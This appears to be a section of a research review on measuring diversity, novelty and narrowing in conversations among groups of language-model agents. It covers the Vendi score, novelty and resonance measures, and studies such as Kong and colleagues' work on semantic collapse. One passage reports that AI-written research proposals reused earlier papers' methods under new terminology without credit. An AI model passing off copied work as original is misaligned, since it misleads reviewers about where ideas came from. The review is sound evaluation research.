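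None of the 21 measures responded to only one ingredient. A falling Vendi score can therefore mean that a group has fewer ideas, that one idea has come to dominate, or that the ideas have moved closer together. The test used single sentences from an encyclopedia, so the ranking of the measures may differ for long messages between agents.

### How nonsense misleads the measures

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours likely tokens. At 0 it always picks the likeliest one, and higher values bring the probabilities closer together. A token that is a million times likelier than another at a temperature of 1 is only a thousand times likelier at 2. If the model has one sensible token to choose from and 100,000 absurd ones, each a million times less likely at a temperature of 1, it picks an absurd token about 9 percent of the time at that temperature and about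 99 percent of the time at 2.

When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, grew about 36-fold, while the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02 and the distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini showed the same pattern, with 21 times the vocabulary and a drop in the distance between runs from 0.27 to 0.04. Many messages were jumbles of code, names and word fragments from several languages, so it would be wrong to conclude from the vocabulary that the agents had become far more inventive, or from the distances that they were all talking about the same thing.

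Kong and colleagues suggest that incoherent messages give later replies nothing to develop, so the runs don't diverge. Averaging probably contributes too, because two large collections of random words will have almost the same average meaning, even if they share few words. The value is high at temperature 0, even though the model always picks the likeliest token, because the agents had different names in each run. These small differences were enough to send the conversations in different directions.

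Nonsense can also make runs look more diverse. Kong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-7B, while copies of it talked to each other. At each step the model produced six continuations, and the training rewarded those that were far in meaning from the previous two rounds, from the first three rounds and from what the other agents were saying. This increased the distance between runs by 0.26 compared with the untrained model, and it was the only one of their interventions that increased it significantly.

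The transcripts showed that the runs were far apart because each had degenerated into repeating its own gibberish. One kept repeating variants of "next step" in English and Chinese. Distance from the starting point was misleading too. It rose by 0.40 when the researchers measured from the first ten rounds, but by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant, when they measured from the second ten. The agents had made one large jump into nonsense and then stayed there. The word count was a useful warning sign in this experiment, because the vocabulary stopped growing early.

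Gibberish can therefore raise or lower the same measure, depending on whether all runs produce the same random mixture or each run keeps repeating its own phrases. None of these formulas tests whether a text makes sense. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality. Reading some of the transcripts would also have revealed both problems.

### What else changes the numbers

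In agents' conversations, too, messages on the same topic tend to be more similar. Kong and colleagues sorted messages by topic using only word counts, then compared the messages' embeddings. Messages on the same topic were 0.41 apart on average, compared with 0.68 for messages on different topics. A group that explores one problem in depth therefore tends to look less diverse than one that talks about many things.

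Length matters because a longer text mixes more content into one embedding. In one comparison, language models' messages stayed closer to the opening message than Reddit users' messages did. Adjusting for length shrank this gap by 24 or 36 percent, depending on how the researchers modelled its effect. Style can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues try to limit this by requiring every proposal to have the same four parts, but researchers can't impose that structure on free conversation.

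The choice of embedding model changes the scores and sometimes the rankings. Chen and colleagues studied five types of group, and for one of them the Vendi score was 8.1 with an OpenAI embedding model and 5.8 with another, BGE. The most and least diverse types stayed the same, but two in the middle swapped places. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance was bad at detecting unevenly distributed topics with one embedding model and good at it with another. An embedding model built to represent style could not track diversity of meaning.

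A comparison with human writing depends on which writing the researchers choose. Lai and colleagues also measure how far agents' posts are from Reddit posts, and they warn that the result reflects genre, length and typical phrasing as well as novelty. They exclude posts in non-Latin scripts from this comparison because almost all of their Reddit sample is in Latin script, so those posts would be far from nearly everything in it regardless of their meaning.

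### Telling narrowing from a change of topic

The distance from the starting point shows whether a conversation has moved, and the Vendi score of equal-sized samples shows how broad it is at each stage, wherever it has moved to. Kong and colleagues treat a falling Vendi score together with a levelling distance from the start as a sign of narrowing. The reasoning is easiest to follow with a forum that begins by discussing overdue library books:

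| What happens on the forum | Distance from the start | Vendi score within each interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agents move on to grief and discuss it just as broadly | Rises | Stays about the same |
| They keep discussing overdue books, but only variations on the stamp card | Changes little | Falls |
| They move on to grief and keep making the same point about it | Rises, then levels off | Falls |
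| They go through the same wide range of library proposals again and again | Stays low | Stays about the same |

The agents in the last row's forum have stopped exploring, though their output hasn't narrowed. A Vendi score for each interval can't show this, but a score for the whole run would stop rising. The third row is ambiguous because posts about some subjects are naturally closer together than posts about others. A fair test would compare the agents with people who discuss the same question at the same length, as Kong and colleagues did with six Reddit threads.

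The distance between runs then shows whether separate groups narrow towards the same place or different ones. A measure that doesn't use embeddings can guard against an embedding model's quirks. Kong and colleagues calculate an effective number of topics from word counts by taking the exponential of entropy, as the Vendi score does. If that number and the Vendi score both fall while the text still makes sense, narrowing is a much better explanation than a change of topic.

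## Measuring whether output is new and useful

Suppose five agents on the library forum each describe a different policy that libraries adopted decades ago. The Vendi score of their posts would be high, but none of the posts would be new. If all five instead worked out the details of one good new idea, the score would be low. Measures of variety only compare the texts in a set with one another. We have to compare a text with earlier texts to find out whether it is new, and test it against some purpose to find out whether it is useful.

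### Counting new and successful changes

Both tests are easiest when every attempt gets a score. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where models propose changes to a program that trains a small language model, a change stays in place only if it improves the program's result. For *N* proposals, the researchers calculate

*V* = (1/*N*) Σ *v*ᵢ,  *P* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ᵢ,  *H* = (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ.

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if proposal *i* is kept, *n*ᵢ is 1 if it doesn't repeat an earlier proposal in the run, and *h*ᵢ is 1 if the model's reasoning doesn't base the idea on a specific outside source. Each is 0 otherwise. So *V* is the share of changes kept, *P* is P-novelty and *H* is H-novelty. The exact version of P-novelty counts a proposal as a repeat only if both its settings and their values match an earlier one, while the broader version ignores the values.

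| Model | P-novelty (broader) | P-novelty (exact) | H-novelty | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.91 | not available | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.22 | 0.96 | not available | 0.28 |

Two models have no H-novelty score because their developers don't release the raw reasoning.

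GPT-5.5 had the highest share of changes kept and the lowest broader P-novelty. In 64 of its 100 proposals, it changed the same settings as in the previous proposal. A high share of changes kept doesn't guarantee a good final result, because the measure ignores the size of each improvement. Out of 100 proposals, twenty improvements of 0.0001 give a share of 0.20 and a total gain of 0.002, while five improvements of 0.001 give a share of 0.05 and a total gain of 0.005. Across the six models, the share kept was negatively correlated with total improvement (−0.63), although with so few models this could easily be chance.

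Across the six models, broader P-novelty had the strongest positive correlation with total improvement, at 0.79. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least that strong would still appear about 6 percent of the time. Proposals that changed a new setting or combination of settings made up 37 percent of all proposals and produced 63 percent of the improvement. But models tend to try new settings early in a run, when improvements are probably easier to find, so timing may explain part of this. The experiment also covers only one research task.

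### Comparing attempts with people's solutions

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a task. Three annotators rated 300 of the agents' attempts from 0 (routine) to 4 (a fundamentally different view of the problem), always relative to earlier attempts in the same run. The researchers then tested three families of automatic measures against these ratings:

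| Family | Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | GPT-5, with the annotators' rating scale | 0.73 |
| Distance between embeddings | To the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| | To the average of earlier attempts | 0.59 |
| | Average distance to all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| New concepts | Distance of each concept from earlier ones | 0.54 |
| | Share of concepts not seen before | 0.51 |

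The average distance does worse than the nearest distance, probably because it can miss repetition. If an agent repeats its second attempt after trying eight unrelated approaches, the nearest distance is 0 but the average distance is still large. A fourth embedding measure, based on a network of similar attempts, had a correlation of −0.33. It gave higher scores to attempts with more links to earlier ones, so it was closer to measuring the opposite of novelty.

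To measure H-novelty, Bhushan and colleagues compared each attempt with public human solutions. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 of these, too many for a judge to read for every attempt. A language model first summarized all the solutions, so that differences in coding style would matter less. The researchers then used embeddings to find the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 rated from 0 to 4 how much the agent's approach differed from them.

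On this test, agents running on GPT-5 averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human gold-medal solutions, but only about 21 percent of the GPT-5 runs performed well enough for any medal. Working solutions to the wrong competition, such as an image classifier entered in a contest about text, averaged 2.39. Bhushan and colleagues take the gap between 1.42 and 2.39 as evidence that the agents weren't diverging aimlessly. But an irrelevant solution can score higher than a gold-medal one on this measure, so a high score means little without a separate test of usefulness.

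### Distance from the nearest predecessor

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, used the nearest-distance measure to study evolutionary search. In this method, a program gives a model some of the best solutions so far, asks for variations, scores them and keeps the best for the next round. The novelty of a solution *a* is

nov(*a*) = min *D*(*a*, *b*),

where *b* runs over all earlier solutions and *D* is a distance suited to the task. When the task was to find a short round trip through 30 or 60 cities, the distance depended on which cities were next to each other on the route. Starting the same trip in a different city therefore didn't count as new. For equations, the researchers compared the outputs, so rewriting a formula without changing its results added no novelty either. Posts on a forum rarely allow such a precise comparison.

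The study covered 15 models and eight tasks. Neither a run's average novelty nor its novelty in the first round predicted how good its final solution was. The best predictor was how often the search improved on its best solution so far, even slightly. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the solutions in a round were close together. For instance, Mistral-7B kept producing novel routes without improving much, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually concentrated on one region and kept improving.

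This seems to conflict with the positive correlation that Zhao and colleagues found. The difference may be because every proposal in their experiment modified the current best program, so even a change to a new setting stayed close to something that worked. Bhushan and colleagues found almost no correlation between changes in novelty and changes in performance from one attempt to the next. Novelty may therefore help some searches, but it can't be used to measure success.

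The formula also biases comparisons between the start and end of a run. Each new solution adds another predecessor, and the minimum over a larger set can only stay the same or fall, so the same text can score lower if it arrives later.

### Whether later texts take up an idea

The measures so far look only backwards. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, also looked forwards, to see whether new patterns of speech lasted. They analyzed about 45,000 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, described each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. The surprise of a speech with mixture *s*, for a reader who expects mixture *r*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

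KLD(*s* | *r*) = Σ *s*ᵢ log₂(*s*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ).

Novelty is a speech's average surprise relative to the *w* speeches before it. Transience is its average surprise relative to the *w* speeches after it. Resonance is novelty minus transience, so it is high when a speech differs from earlier speeches but resembles later ones.

Suppose the library forum has three topics. The existing discussion is mostly about reminders. One post proposes letting readers keep books until somebody requests them, and another is noise about umbrellas.

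| | Reminders | Loan rules | Umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing discussion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New idea | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For the new idea, the surprise relative to the existing discussion is

0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) = −0.3 + 2.4 + 0 = 2.1 bits.

The noise has the same three terms in a different order, so its novelty is also 2.1. If the agents ignore the noise and return to reminders in the next two posts, its transience is 2.1 and its resonance is 0. If the two posts after the new idea both have the same mixture as the idea, its transience is 0 and its resonance is 2.1. If only one does, the resonance is 1.05.

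Resonance measures uptake, whatever the reason for it, so the noise would also have scored 2.1 if the other agents had started chatting about umbrellas. During steady drift, resonance stays near 0 even as the subject changes completely, because each post is about as far from the posts before it as from those after it. A good idea can also score low, as a correct solution could if it ends a thread. Barron and colleagues found that in the parliament's later period, committee reports were often highly novel but had little resonance, because the assembly increasingly accepted them with minimal discussion.

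No published study appears to have applied resonance to a population of language agents, but some have applied it to pairs of a person and a model. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adapted it to stories that people wrote with an AI system, using a language model's prediction error in place of topics. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people's turns were more novel than the model's and had a higher average resonance (−0.38 compared with −1.40). Both differences may be partly due to the model continuing what the person has started.

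The closest work on populations is *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of five agents discussed short news reports. A language model split the agents' statements into single claims, marked those that went beyond the report, and checked how well they survived in later rounds. Within a given set of discussion rules, survival rates tended to be lower when agents made more distinct claims, with an average correlation of −0.71 across the nine sets of rules tested. However, the survival rate tracks a claim only in later statements by the agent that made it, so it measures persistence more than influence. A separate measure, survival length, tracks claims across agents. Neither measures whether a claim is true.

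### Output that stays new and learnable

Resonance applies to a single text. Hughes and colleagues apply their two conditions, novelty and learnability, to a whole system's output, and they call the system open-ended if it meets both. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the output at time *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with

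E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)],

where E is the expected value. It is learnable if, whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Suppose an observer has read the first 100 posts in a forum and would predict post 200 with an error of 3. Learnability requires that reading the first 150 posts instead would reduce this error. Novelty requires that an observer who has read only the first 100 would predict some post after number 200 with an error above 3.

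The choice of error affects what counts as new. An observer who predicts exact words will find every rewording of the stamp card somewhat new, but one who predicts which policy a post proposes will not. The observer may be a person or a program, such as the AI observer in *TerraLingua*. The observer's memory matters too. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles and eventually forgets what a derivative is. An article on the chain rule then becomes harder to follow, so the series stops being learnable for that reader.

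No experiment can confirm that a system will keep producing novel output forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned an expanding range of tasks in a simulated world but whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from, but only within Go.

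A system can also stay active without becoming open-ended. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes an evolutionary simulation with no language agents and no score rewarding any particular behaviour. In 7 of 12 runs, a sizeable share of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations, but the complexity of what evolved levelled off in all seven. So even if a population of agents keeps some of its inventions, we still need to check whether later inventions go further than earlier ones.

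### Recombination and disguised copying

To show that a post is a recombination, a researcher has to trace its parts to their sources. Evolutionary search makes this fairly easy, because the program can record which earlier solutions it showed the model. On a forum, someone has to search for the sources. The stamp-card post combines cafés' loyalty cards with libraries' efforts to get books back. Even if both parts are old, the combination is new if nobody has joined them before.

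Distances alone don't reveal whether an idea combines two earlier ones or varies just one of them. If two ideas are unrelated, an embedding exactly halfway between them is at a cosine distance of 0.29 from each. The combination would look moderately new, and so would a loose variation on either idea. Similarity also doesn't prove that one idea came from another, since two authors can arrive at the same idea independently.

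Copying is especially hard to detect when a model changes the terminology. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents and score each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, a 4 meant that much of it mixed two or three earlier works, and a 1 meant that it was completely original.

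The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24 percent of the 50 documents. One proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of its method matched that paper too. Reviewers in an earlier study had seen this proposal without noticing the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for copying.

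Experts who expect copying may be too quick to see it, and in four cases researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered a score by at least two points. Gupta and Pruthi didn't have experts search human-written proposals for copying in the same way, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. The documents came from 2024 or earlier, so the rate for current models may differ. A score of 4 doesn't always mean poor work, since mixing two or three earlier methods can be creative in Boden's sense. The problem with these documents was that they didn't credit their sources.

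Automatic checks did much worse than the experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet received both a proposal and its source, each recognized the copying about 89 percent of the time. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, the rates fell to 69 and 51 percent. The research search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 cases tested. The main difficulty is therefore finding the source, so a population that takes ideas from an obscure source could easily appear inventive.

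### Language models as judges of novelty

Expert searches take hours, so many researchers ask a language model whether an idea is new. Bhushan and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge that agreed fairly well with people, with a correlation of 0.73. Removing parts of its instructions lowered the correlation only slightly, to between 0.68 and 0.71. But they gave the judge all the relevant earlier attempts. Comparing an idea with everything people have written is much harder.

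In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on that harder task. They selected papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers had agreed on whether the work was original. In one test, a judge had to choose the more novel of two ideas. Merely telling it that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its choice in more than half the pairs. Accuracy could shift by over 50 percentage points and sometimes fell below chance.

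The same change in instructions can help one judge and hurt another. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against crediting trivial contributions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.7 points higher on a set that included AI-written ideas, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8.2 points lower. Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped little. The accuracy figures for the AI-written ideas depend on the researchers' assumption that these ideas were less novel than highly rated human papers. The verdicts are unstable regardless of that assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

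Judges also tend to avoid extreme scores. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models mostly gave research ideas a 3 or 4 out of 5 and seldom called an idea "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on 1,381 ideas that humans had scored for novelty. The models almost always missed the ideas at either end of the scale, though Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Their explanations still resembled those of experts, so a convincing explanation is not good evidence that the score is right.

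Model judges may also prefer AI-written ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions generated by models with questions reconstructed from published papers. Model judges favoured the generated questions, while experts preferred those from the papers and found many of the generated ones too narrow. Part of the judges' preference comes from the design, which compared the best-scoring of five generated questions with one from a paper. If all six were equally good and the scores were random, without ties, a generated question would win five times out of six. This advantage wouldn't explain why the judges favoured the generated questions even more when they saw all six together.

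For a population of agents, a model judge is therefore most trustworthy when it compares a post with specific earlier posts. Researchers can test the judge by repeating each comparison with different instructions, and by adding nonsense posts and disguised copies of earlier ones to see whether it flags them. In mathematics, a verifier can check whether a result is correct instead of the judge, but it can't check whether somebody has already published the result.

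### How the measures respond to different kinds of output

The table lists the response we would expect from each measure. Several entries follow from the formulas and not from experiments.

| Measure | Copying | Recombination | Drift | Random text | A real advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of a set | Low if agents copy one another, but can be high if they copy varied outside sources | Usually rises a little | Can rise over a whole run | High or low, depending on the kind of nonsense | May hardly change |
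| Share of changes kept | High if the copied changes work | High if the combinations work | Low, unless changes happen to help | Near 0 | Counts once, however large |
| P-novelty (exact) | 0 for repeats of the agent's own work, but outside material counts as new | New | New | New | New |
| H-novelty from credited sources | New if the model doesn't mention its source | New if the model doesn't mention its sources | New | New | New |
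| Two-step comparison with human solutions | Low if the search finds the source | Low to moderate | Can be high | Doesn't count unless it runs, but irrelevant solutions score high | High if the method is unusual |
| Distance from nearest predecessor | Near 0 if the source is among the predecessors | Moderate | Small at each step | Usually high | High for a new approach, low for a small but decisive change |
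| Resonance | Near 0 for a repeat of recent posts | High if others take it up | Near 0 if steady | Near 0, unless others copy it | High if others build on it, low if it ends the discussion |
| Novelty plus learnability | Fails on novelty | Passes only while new combinations keep surprising the observer | Can pass without being useful | Fails | One advance isn't enough |
| Expert search for sources | Detects it if the experts find the source | Detects it, and grades how much comes from earlier work | Not designed for this | Can pass as original | Passes |
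| Language model as judge | Often misses it without the source | Verdict may depend on the instructions | Little evidence | Little evidence | Often gets only a middling score |

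## Do agents left to talk among themselves run out of ideas?

The most direct evidence that they do comes from Kong and colleagues' experiment on what they call semantic collapse. The agents talked in groups of three, with no topic or goal. A short prompt told them that they existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do anything they wanted, alone or together. The researchers ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini), for a total of 15.

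When the researchers grouped the text from Phi-4 runs in an infinite space by meaning, it fell into two clusters. Typical words were "clarify", "guidance" and "relevance" in one, and "feedback", "improvement" and "strategies" in the other. Phi-4 was trained as an assistant, and it apparently keeps talking about assistance even when no one needs help.

### Movement and breadth over 1,000 rounds

The groups moved away from their opening remarks at first and then mostly stopped. In the second half of the run (the last 500 rounds), their output averaged a cosine distance of 0.192 from their first ten rounds. That distance grew by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, too little to distinguish from no growth. The distance they reached also depended on the early rounds. A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds alone predicted the distance around round 1,000 with an average error of 0.06.

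This plateau doesn't show that the groups ran out of ideas, since a conversation can keep changing while it stays equally far from its start. Human discussions level off too. In a separate comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, the second comment was already 0.690 from the first on average, and the 92nd was 0.748 from it. The agents differed mainly in how far they got. Their second message was 0.283 from the first, and their 92nd was 0.458 from it. (The figure of 0.192 is lower still because it compares averages over ten rounds, which smooth out the differences between messages.)

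The Vendi score is a more direct test for narrowing. It fell from 0.716 in the first third of a conversation to 0.696 in the last third, a decline of 0.020 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.038. At those scores, ten short fragments of text contained the equivalent of 7.2 distinct ones early on and 7.0 later. By this measure, the agents' output probably narrowed, but only by about 3 percent in 1,000 rounds.

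Kong and colleagues found a larger change when they sorted the text into topics by its words instead of using embeddings. The effective number of topics in ten rounds fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, a drop of 31 percent. The result held whether they allowed for 10 topics or 50. The change in topics from one interval to the next also shrank by more than a third, so faster turnover did not make up for the narrower range.

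The agents also repeated themselves more. A compression program replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text takes less space. When the program could refer back to the conversation so far, it compressed new text more late in a run than early on. The run's own history also became slightly more useful for compressing new text than the history of another run by the same model, so the agents were reusing material from their own conversation as well as their model's stock phrases.

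All of these results point to narrowing, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. "Collapse" is a strong word for a 3 percent drop in the Vendi score.

### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues also gave groups of agents six questions from AskReddit, a forum where people answer open-ended questions. They compared 20,000 tokens of each conversation with the same amount of text from the human thread. The normalized Vendi score was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for agents, which means that 20 passages from the human threads were about as varied as 11 completely different passages, and 20 from the agents were about as varied as five. People scored higher than agents on every question and higher than each of the four models tested.

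Most of this large gap was there from the start, because the agents' messages were already alike. Between the early and late parts of the threads, the human score rose by 0.025 and the agents' score fell by 0.015. Only the 0.040 difference between these changes is evidence of narrowing over time.

Reddit is also an unusual standard for a closed group, because new people keep joining a thread and bring their own experiences and whatever they have just read. Many answer without looking at the other answers. When the researchers adjusted for the number of contributors, the gap shrank to 0.225 or 0.281, depending on how they modelled its effect. No adjustment can show what three people would say if they talked only to one another for as long as the agents did, with nothing new to read.

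### Thirteen attempts to keep the conversation varied

Kong and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. Most of these tests ran for 200 rounds, with three runs per model. In the table, "lower" and "higher" mark changes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Change | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.5, 1.2 or 2 instead of 0.9 | Lower for Phi-4 at 2 | Lower for GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 at 1.2 and 2 |
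| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | No clear change | Lower for three of four models |
| No long-term memory | No clear change | Lower |
| Retrieval of more varied memories | No clear change | Lower for two of four models |
| Different prompts, including personas and instructions to be diverse | Lower for some prompts with two of four models | Lower for at least one prompt with every model |
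| Three different models in one group | No clear change | Lower |
| Models with relaxed safety training | No clear change | Lower for one of two models |
| Weakening the model's tendency to agree | No clear change | No clear change |
| Penalizing words that would make a reply resemble recent messages | No clear change | Lower |
| Training that rewards distance from earlier messages | Higher, but only because of an early jump into gibberish | Higher, because each run repeated different gibberish |
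| Groups of one, five or ten agents | No clear change | Lower for some group sizes |
| Two other simulation programs, AutoGen and AgentSociety | No clear change | Lower in three of eight tests |
| Unrelated passages in the prompt every 30 rounds | No clear change | No clear change |

None of the changes reliably produced conversations that were both more varied and coherent, but with so few runs, a useful change could easily have gone unnoticed. One prompt told agents to treat remembered messages as a blacklist and to differ from them in at least three respects, such as topic, setting or style. With this prompt, all four models moved further from their starting points on average. GPT-4-mini's estimated gain was 0.089 on a baseline of roughly 0.12, an increase of about 75 percent, but it wasn't statistically significant.

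The many decreases in the right-hand column also call for caution, because the researchers compared all the prompts for a given model with the same three baseline runs. If those runs happened to be unusually far apart, every prompt would appear to bring runs closer together. The three pairwise distances among three runs also aren't independent, so the significance tests probably make the decreases look more certain than they are.

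The test with passages unrelated to the conversation matters most for the theory that closed loops are to blame, because it is the only one that brought in outside material during a run. But the program didn't store the passages in the agents' memories, so the test shows only that a brief, irrelevant interruption has no lasting effect. A steady supply of relevant information might still have one.

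The prompt closest to a task set up a brainstorming session about research. One agent proposed ideas, another criticized them, and the third had to keep separate lines of thought going. GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 moved less from their starting points with this prompt than with the default one, perhaps because research offers fewer subjects to explore than an infinite space. The agents still couldn't find out whether any idea worked, so we can't conclude from these experiments that agents with a goal and real feedback would narrow in the same way.

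Kong and colleagues note that they tried only one or a few of the many possible versions of each change. They tested ten models, including three frontier models, and saw no sign that more capable models narrow less, but they don't rule out that future models will.

### Copying as a possible mechanism

Kong and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the narrowing. Early in a conversation, some words and phrases happen to be more common than others. Induction heads, the copying components described earlier, make common continuations more likely and rare ones less likely. The resulting messages are added to the transcript, so the imbalance is greater the next time a model reads it.

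To test whether rare words disappear, the researchers identified the most and least common words in the first 40 rounds of each run and followed them over 200 rounds. In the final ten rounds, 92 percent of the common words still appeared, compared with 17 percent of the rare ones.

Much of this difference would appear even if no words were falling out of use. A word that appears on average once every 40 rounds throughout a conversation has only about a 22 percent chance of appearing in any given ten rounds. To measure how much the agents lost beyond that, we would need the same figures for human conversations or shuffled transcripts, which the analysis doesn't include. The agents also kept introducing new rare words, since their total vocabulary grew faster than random draws would predict. The result is compatible with the proposed loop but weak evidence for it.

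Kong and colleagues replayed transcripts through Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta whose internals researchers can inspect. They first located the model's induction heads by feeding it random sequences of tokens, each sequence twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the repeat only by copying the first pass.

They then tested whether the heads favoured a word's usual successor, using words that had mostly been followed by one word but occasionally by others. For example, "shared" might have mostly preceded "space" but once preceded "silence". Across 759 such cases, the model typically rated the usual successor about 50 times as likely as the alternatives, and it was the model's top prediction 61 percent of the time. The four strongest induction heads put 21 percent of their attention (the weight that a head gives to each earlier token) on places where the usual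 successor had appeared, and 13 percent on comparable places with other successors. Their bias toward the usual successor also grew somewhat over the conversation (*p* = 0.038).

Llama 3 copies frequent continuations, and may do so more as a conversation goes on, but this doesn't establish that copying causes the narrowing. Induction heads also work on ordinary human text, where they help a model reuse a name or technical term correctly. The researchers didn't disable the heads to see whether conversations would stay broader without them. The narrowing is also in meaning, and repeating a phrase is different from repeating an idea.

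They did test a rival explanation, that agents converge because they are too inclined to agree. They adjusted Llama 3's internal activity, which reduced its bias towards a user's stated opinion by 58 percent. The adjusted model resisted agreeing even that 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations converged just as before. The tendency to agree is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of convergence in this model, although the adjustment left a good part of that tendency in place.

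### Chains of agents in 2024

Researchers who study human culture have long known that repeated retelling pulls stories towards certain forms. In a classic method from 1932, each person passes a text to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* applied this method to language models. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts and ran through 50 agents. All the agents in a chain had the same instruction, which was either to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it.

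To measure the pull, the researchers fitted a line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

The slope *s* measures how much of the original difference between texts survives. Suppose we score texts for positivity from 0 to 1, and the fitted line has *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2. A text that starts at 0 ends at 0.4, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. The attractor is at 0.5, because a text that starts there also ends there. The flatter the line, the stronger the attractor, and if *s* = 0, every chain ends at the same value.

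The pull was stronger when the instruction was looser. Kong and colleagues gave their agents a very loose instruction, so those agents may have settled more than agents with a definite job would. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2024 chains used older models and were measured on properties such as toxicity and length, which reveal little about the ideas in a text.

Earlier that year, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, had groups of ten agents pass stories to their neighbours for ten generations. The stories within each generation became more alike, and less like those of the first generation. This happened fastest when every agent saw every other agent's story. The results were preliminary, with five simulations per type of network and a similarity measure that compared words. Still, they suggest that distance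 from the first generation can be a misleading measure of novelty, since it would have made these groups' stories look increasingly novel even as they grew more alike.

### Why different models end in different places

Even if every model's conversations settle, different models may settle in different places. Suppose a single number *x* describes a conversation, and at each step model A changes it to 0.5*x* + 1 while model B changes it to 0.5*x* + 3. Starting from 0, A goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2, while B goes through 3, 4.5 and 5.25 and approaches 6. Each model halves the remaining distance to its endpoint at every step, so any two runs of the same model get closer together, but the gap between the two models grows from 0 towards 4.

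Real conversations show a similar pattern. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on 200-round conversations to recognize which of their five models had produced a text, then tested it on separate 1,000-round runs. The models became no harder to tell apart as these runs went on. The classifier identified the right model for 93 percent of the first 200 rounds and 99 percent of the last 200, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

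The direction of change also varied among the four models that Kong and colleagues compared. In all four, the agents made fewer statements and asked more questions as the conversation went on. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards language about the group, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards language about the individual. GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached in tone, and the other three became warmer.

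Ko and Geiping looked for such endpoints in 20-turn debates between pairs of agents. Before comparing the texts, they subtracted the average embedding for each debate topic to remove differences due to the topic rather than the model. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages began close to those of other models and then moved towards a separate region of the embedding space. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend.

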